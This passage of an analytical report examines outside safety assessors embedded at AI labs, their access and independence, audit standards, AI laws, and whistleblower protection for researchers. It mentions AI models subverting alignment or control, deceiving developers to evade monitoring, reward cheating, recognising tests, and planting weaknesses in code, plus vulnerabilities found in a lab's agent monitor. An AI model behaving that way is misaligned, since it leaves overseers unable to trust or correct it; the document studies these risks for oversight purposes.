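Dario Amodei then said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

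Charnock, who also led the proposal for access levels AL1 to AL3, wants assessors to have "employee-like" access, meaning the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, including access to systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues say a lab should give its reasons when it refuses a request. They also recommend that assessment be continuous, because a lab's models and permissions change all the time, and that assessors publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

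Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat processors, and they usually have a legal right to be there. But assessors at AI labs are there by invitation, which the lab can withdraw.

### What OpenAI signed

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One term was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

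According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

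METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may get access to, depending on the task, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. This is far more access than a week with a finished model. But Mowshowitz concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had said in September.

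Transluce, one of the assessors, will get internal information that outside evaluators haven't generally had, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
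| Access | The same as comparable employees | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI may request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
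| Disputes | The board or another oversight body hears serious ones | Unclear | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the nonprofit's board |

The terms are still a large improvement on those OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit any publication for written approval. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce may now describe the conditions they work under and say when a restriction has weakened their conclusions.

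### Talking to employees

Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

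OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, so the list does little to limit assessors who already know whom to ask for. But as Von Arx pointed out, employees are useful because they tell outsiders what they have missed, and assessors won't know to request a meeting with someone if they don't know that person has relevant knowledge.

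The rule also discourages people from raising concerns quietly, because OpenAI would learn who had made contact. Staff may have become more nervous about this after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation.

Assessors also have trouble publishing what they learn in conversation. Apollo Research can't use information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor raised an alarm about a training run and that the team ignored it for a week. Apollo can report the alarm if the logs show it. If the logs are gone and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the ignored alarm.

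Such a rule makes some sense, because people misremember things and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But interpretability researchers often rely on facts that engineers never wrote down, and the rule gives OpenAI the final say on those facts.

### A route to the people who can stop a release

The agreement with Transluce covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public will therefore hear only about models it can already use, and will not see results for the ones that most worry OpenAI's own staff.

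However, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee if necessary. This gives it more direct access to people who can stop a release than most in-house interpretability researchers appear to have. The committee's part-time members may struggle to judge a technical finding, but they will receive it from Transluce rather than through a summary by OpenAI's management.

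OpenAI keeps control in less obvious ways. It reviews and approves the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In terms of the six questions, Transluce controls its own pay, since it accepts no money from OpenAI, but not its computing power, since OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices.

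Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Goodfire has a different job

Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to examine OpenAI's models during training. They bring expertise that OpenAI seemed to need, since nobody appears to have read the models' activations after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI describes the purpose of Goodfire's work as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work but is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

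That description seems fair. In the three lines model, this kind of help is first-line work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than another critical report would. But OpenAI announced Goodfire alongside three organisations whose main task is to form an independent judgment, so a reader could easily assume that Goodfire has the same task.

The repair work also limits what Goodfire can later vouch for. Once OpenAI has adjusted its training in response to a feature that Goodfire found, that feature is a poor test of the finished model. Goodfire could keep other detectors secret from the training team, but that would withhold useful tools from its primary audience.

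Goodfire also has an interest in showing that labs should use interpretability during training, because it previously worked on rewarding a model according to the model's own activations.

The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it believed it could be more valuable without the sale. Turning down a sale of that size is stronger evidence than most assessors have given that they want to stay separate from the company they assess.

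But OpenAI could make another offer for Goodfire. Someone who owned 1% of Goodfire would receive $50 million from a $5 billion sale, and might hesitate before embarrassing the most likely buyer. Goodfire also has a commercial reason to be strict, because other labs would have little use for an interpretability company that missed an obvious fault at OpenAI.

METR's assessment is a useful comparison because it takes place at the same lab and also concerns training. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to do. It may run checkpoints and read their output, along with transcripts and monitoring records from the run.

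| Question | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reports to | Mixed: its own management, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Pass: its own leadership |
| Money, computing power, pay | Unclear who pays; OpenAI has considered buying the company | Unclear for this work; METR took no payment from Anthropic |
| What it may see | Pass for this task: the internals of models in training | Mixed: outputs of checkpoints and records from one training run |
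| Who picks its questions | Mostly OpenAI, which needs its training runs debugged | Mostly METR, within one training run |
| Who decides what it publishes | Unclear, though Goodfire plans to publish findings | Unclear |
| Can its findings stop a release? | Apparently not | Apparently not |

METR is more independent than Goodfire, but Goodfire can look deeper into the models. The imaginary outside and in-house teams differed in much the same way, except that METR and Goodfire work in the same building. If a model in that training run recognised tests without saying so, METR could easily miss it. Goodfire might find it, but its first duty would be to help OpenAI fix it.

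OpenAI could narrow this gap fairly easily by letting METR request analyses from Goodfire, choose the checkpoints, and repeat a few of the results. METR could then use evidence from the activations without building every tool itself.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest embedded assessment so far took place at Anthropic and began before the September promises. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

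METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The estimate relied largely on an index of benchmark scores, which had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

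Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

The explanation is plausible, because competitors would want details of how a lab makes progress. But an outsider can't tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR, which can tell, had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

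Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a result. But because Anthropic could cancel part of the assessment, METR didn't fully control its own questions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

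Even so, METR learned something that no outsider could have. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

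The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the pace as the mark of "dramatically accelerated" progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence, went further in a personal post and judged that Anthropic had passed the mark for dramatic acceleration (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

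Many Anthropic employees presumably knew that the private report was less confident than the public one, but METR could say so in public. This is the best evidence so far that embedding outsiders adds something an in-house team can't. It is less clear whether METR changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models about three and a half weeks later, but Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as a leading concern in September.

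None of METR's published findings from this assessment depend on reading a model's activations. There seems to be no public case yet of an embedded assessor checking a lab's interpretability results.

### Dependence without payment

METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an assessor that refuses a lab's money can need the lab's goodwill to get the access its work requires.

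Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't automatically lead to exclusion. In May, METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report, partly because an employee survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic let METR in three months later. But METR is unusually well known, and shutting it out would have attracted attention. A small interpretability institute that made the same complaint might not be invited back.

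Job offers from labs are another source of dependence. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Such cases will probably be common, because few people have the skills for this kind of assessment and the labs can pay them far more than a nonprofit can.

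Waiting periods are the usual remedy. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. A wait before an assessor joins the lab would protect the assessment. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a wait before an assessor joins one of the lab's competitors, which would mainly protect the lab's secrets.

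### Does outside advice change what labs do?

In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review part of its safety testing for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone can retrain such a model, so OpenAI had retrained it to be dangerous to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do. METR read the methods and early results and met the researchers, but didn't repeat the experiments. It sent 17 recommendations to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group.

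OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, though METR's own breakdown adds up to 8.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways of drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Extra tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI implemented the urgent recommendations more often, five of the six by METR's count. For example, it reran all the models on a corrected version of a biology test and added training data that more closely resembled the test. Outside advice can therefore improve a lab's methods before a release, even when the advisers can't compel the lab to follow it.

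The remaining urgent item was a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable, and so dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but did not tell METR what they were. It accepted advice on how to measure the model more readily than this request, which would have let outsiders check the decision.

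OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. It wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights at all. METR had to submit its account for approval, and removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

Advice from researchers placed inside a lab may take effect faster. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in versions dating from 21 July or earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A continuous assessment would make the patches easy to verify, because the assessors could try the same attacks again the following week.

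### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale for how far people should trust an outside audit of an AI company. The scale measures the strength of the audit's conclusion, whereas AL1 to AL3 measure access to the model.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mostly judge particular systems | A baseline for every leading developer; the best of current practice |
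| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and judge risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It read a private risk report and interviewed staff, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied and could not complete the check on computing power. The redactions don't affect this rating much, because they limited what readers could verify, not what METR saw.

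For interpretability, the higher levels would require assessors to check things that they now largely take on trust. For instance, they would have to confirm that the checkpoint they received is the model the lab runs, and that nobody filtered the training data before the assessors searched it.

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company. Standard contracts would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but would also gain from a larger market for it. The paper also proposes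 a body with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would help to keep these groups honest too.

OpenAI's programme only partly meets these proposals. Transluce refuses payment, which addresses the financial concern, but OpenAI chose all four organisations itself, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the experiment there. The four have good reputations, and Mowshowitz calls them good picks, but a lab with something to hide could choose worse ones under the same system.

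Waiting periods for individual researchers also wouldn't cover an acquisition of Goodfire. A rule could keep one researcher from leaving Goodfire for OpenAI the week after an assessment, but if OpenAI bought the company, every assessor would change employer on the same day. An agreement with an interpretability company would need a separate clause on acquisitions, such as a ban on takeover talks during the assessment and for a year afterwards.

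## What do laws require, and what protects a researcher who reports bad news?

None of the main laws on advanced AI yet requires a lab to separate the people who study a model from the people who train it. They mostly require a lab to publish how it manages its worst risks and to report serious incidents.

### The EU code comes closest to requiring separation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", but does not specify where in the company the evaluators work. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

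The code's rules on responsibility closely resemble the three lines model. They cover the executives who are responsible for a risk because they run research or product development, an executive who monitors how the company handles that risk, and someone who gives the board assurance that the risk management system works. A company is presumed to have met these rules if, among other things, the monitoring executive isn't also responsible for research or products, and the person giving assurance has support from an internal audit function or an equivalent.

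On its face, OpenAI's July reorganisation doesn't fit this well, because one vice-president now runs both research and safety. But OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to somebody else, and a company can comply without following the presumption. The rule applies to only one executive, so an interpretability team could still work for the head of training.

The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, one of which is that staff who assess systemic risks have "sufficient independence" to do so without bias. That would cover interpretability researchers whose results go into a risk assessment. But the code doesn't define how much independence is sufficient, so a lab could reasonably claim that its researchers already have it.

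Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. They can skip this for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they searched early for evaluators and couldn't find any who qualified. The second exception could matter for interpretability because so few outsiders have worked with the internals of a closed model. A lab could also probably satisfy the rule with evaluators who test only the model's behaviour and never see its activations.

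### California and New York require disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it handles the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use. This requirement covers models that are never released to the public, which is useful while Anthropic's pause applies only to general release.

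SB 53 doesn't require any particular team inside the company to do the assessment. A lab could let the training team evaluate its own model and still comply if it describes that arrangement accurately.

One provision requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. Researchers who read a model's activations might be the first to recognise such deception, so their findings could trigger a report. It is unclear whether a hidden intention would count if the model never acted on it.

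New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its duties largely follow California's, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't require companies to separate interpretability researchers from the teams that build the models either.

Of the six questions, these laws mainly affect the one about publication. They limit what a lab may keep from the state and the public, but the lab still decides who manages its researchers, what their budgets are and which questions they study.

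### Federal proposals would put the government inside

Congress was considering stronger rules in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change who examines models from the inside. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft for comment. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third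 parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and at the current pace developers could release several generations of models in that time.

| Proposal | Stage on 4 December 2026 | When the government could stop a model | Who would evaluate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | When it considers the model dangerous, though there would be no binding safety standards | Evaluations set up by the new regulator |
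| MONITOR Act | Bill | By refusing the approval that advanced models would need | Evaluations set up by the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | When it considers the model dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Privately circulated text | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size | Registered evaluators, whom labs may pay |

Government evaluators would have a legal right to be on site at a lab, as bank examiners do at a bank. The lab couldn't cut their pay or decline to invite them back after a critical report. The government would still have to compete with the labs to hire people who can interpret activations.

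How much an interpretability finding matters legally depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a company needs approval before releasing a model, as under the MONITOR Act, an unexplained finding can delay the release until the company explains it. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the same finding probably won't be enough, because the company can offer an innocent interpretation.

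Anthropic's own draft bill would make the regulator's task even harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An ambiguous activation would probably not meet that standard by itself. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

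Under the same draft, labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rules out the most obvious kind of pressure, but an evaluator that the lab both chose and paid would have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI, asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. In their letter (ARI, 2026), the groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The White House has set frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Labs that meet the deadline will hire auditors before Congress has defined auditor independence.

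### Who may report, and to whom

An interpretability researcher who thinks a lab is ignoring a dangerous finding has some legal protection, but it depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

| Rule | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
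| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act, among other laws | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases |

California's SB 53 matters most in practice because so many lab researchers work there. A lab can't use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a report the law protects, and it can't punish them for making one. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter.

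Some interpretability researchers may fall outside the definition. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates incidents, so its members probably count. Someone who studies how a network does addition might not, even if they happen to find something alarming. The protection also doesn't cover embedded assessors, because they work for METR or Apollo Research, not the lab.

California's SB 53 also protects reports to only a narrow list of recipients, which excludes outside safety organisations, journalists and the public. A researcher who takes a worrying result to METR, which has the skill to check it, gets no protection from SB 53 for doing so. The attorney general's office is on the list but is much less likely to understand interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders.

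There is no federal equivalent specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed one in May 2025. The September coalition still listed whistleblower protections among measures that "deserve Congress's attention", but left them out of its minimum demands.

### Would a contested interpretability result qualify?

Suppose a researcher finds signs in a model's activations that the model deliberately plants weaknesses in the code it writes for the lab. A colleague looks at the same activations and thinks the model is only recalling examples of insecure code. The researcher's manager agrees with the colleague, and the lab keeps using the model.

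SB 53 protects a researcher who has reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the researcher turns out to be wrong. The law defines such a risk by roughly the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft: more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An ambiguous activation in a coding model probably falls well short of this standard. The case would be much stronger if suppressing the activation stopped the model from planting the weaknesses, and if the code ran in a hospital network or a power grid.

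The researcher may be better protected if they report a breach of the law. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. If the lab publishes that it has found no evidence of sabotage, the researcher could argue that this is misleading. The lab would reply that it made the statement in good faith after experts disagreed. The law accepts that defence if the statement was also reasonable. Even if the defence succeeded, the researcher might still be protected, because they could have reasonably believed that the lab broke the law.

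No court seems to have decided a case like this, so researchers can't know in advance whether they would be protected. Most interpretability results are also much less dramatic. The evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 weakened confidence in Anthropic's tests but wasn't itself dangerous. If Anthropic hadn't published it, a researcher who reported it to a regulator would have had a weak claim to protection under the first rule, and would have needed to point to a misleading statement to use the second.

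### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None was an interpretability researcher in the narrow sense, but Korbak and Balesni worked on the related problem of keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

OpenAI alleged that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, breaking "the trust essential to our work". The company also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety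 researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each gives a different explanation:

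- Korbak was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI making up its policies as it went along, and says Korbak made every effort to follow them.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. By the letter's account, board members and top executives knew about this, and Balesni checked with superiors and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
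- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter states that she asked for its removal, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said OpenAI had never asked them about a board-level memo mentioned in rumours.

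OpenAI replied on 9 October that the researchers had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

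Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI could have had a written rule that Korbak broke, and Korbak could have broken it while doing what colleagues had always done in such investigations. The main factual dispute is whether the policies were clear. To settle it, an outsider would need the policies, the messages to METR and any approvals. OpenAI has these documents but hasn't published any of them. Companies often have legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, so the silence isn't good evidence against OpenAI. The letter is more specific, but its writers chose which facts to include.

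All three had posted about AI risk in September. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Korbak wrote of being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI fired them three weeks later, which looks suspicious. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, by the letter's count, and there is no sign that the company dismissed many of them. That makes it less likely that OpenAI was punishing open criticism. It could still have wanted to discourage close contact with outside evaluators, which would be more worrying for interpretability.

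In 2024 OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers with ties to its safety work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). We can't tell whether the two episodes form a pattern without knowing how often OpenAI fires people in other departments for leaking.

SB 53 probably wouldn't help the three even if their letter is accurate, because they describe ordinary work with outsiders, and the law protects only reports of a danger or a breach made to a short list of recipients. They asked OpenAI for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. OpenAI signed METR and three other groups in November, though under terms that restrict which employees some assessors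 may approach.

### Two researchers who left for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's at about the same time. Both went to METR. Engels's move is more relevant to interpretability because he co-wrote the DeepMind interpretability team's post on its turn to a more pragmatic approach.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every leading AI company to underinvest in safety, because each would lose too much by falling behind. Benton adds that the public can't demand restraint without seeing what happens inside the labs, and that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. Benton wanted to change companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible, and also calls for stricter reporting of near-misses and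 for minimum standards that outsiders verify.

Engels gave a similar reason. *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a report on Engels's post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that Engels liked working at DeepMind, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and left because the risks had become too high. At METR, Engels planned to study why alignment fails and whether existing safeguards are good enough. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Engels was worried about the next five years.

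These departures suggest that two people who knew the inside of a lab thought they could do more good outside it, despite what they would lose. Engels in particular gave up everyday access to a leading lab's models. The departures are poor evidence that labs suppress findings, because neither person describes a manager burying a result, and Benton stresses that the problem isn't limited to one company.

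### The people who stay

People who resign or get fired are a biased sample of a lab's researchers. News reports miss researchers who feel free to publish, and so have little reason to quit in protest, as well as those who are afraid but may stay and say nothing because of a mortgage or a visa.

Several employees who stayed at Anthropic, including Hubinger, publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts this support with earlier resignations. Benton writes that many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the systems they are building.

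Researchers also have bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions.

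A second-year interpretability researcher with an ambiguous result about next month's model probably can't risk annoying an executive the way a famous scientist whom competitors want to hire can, yet the junior researcher's silence is the one that would matter. Reporting a fault in an unreleased model also means disclosing confidential information, which a general warning about extinction does not.

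It is hard for outsiders to tell when researchers are keeping quiet about bad news. Two labs might each have ten researchers with a troubling result to report. All ten at the first lab write theirs up, but seven at the second keep quiet after seeing a colleague fired. Outsiders hear of ten problems at the first lab and three at the second, and may well conclude that the second lab's models are safer.

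Anonymous surveys would be a better measure than resignations. The EU code already treats survey results showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. A lab could ask its interpretability researchers the same questions before and after a dismissal like those at OpenAI to see whether their answers changed, and could publish the results so that outsiders could see too. The number of reports through California's anonymous channels would be harder to interpret, because a fall could mean that staff have fewer worries or that they no longer trust the channels.
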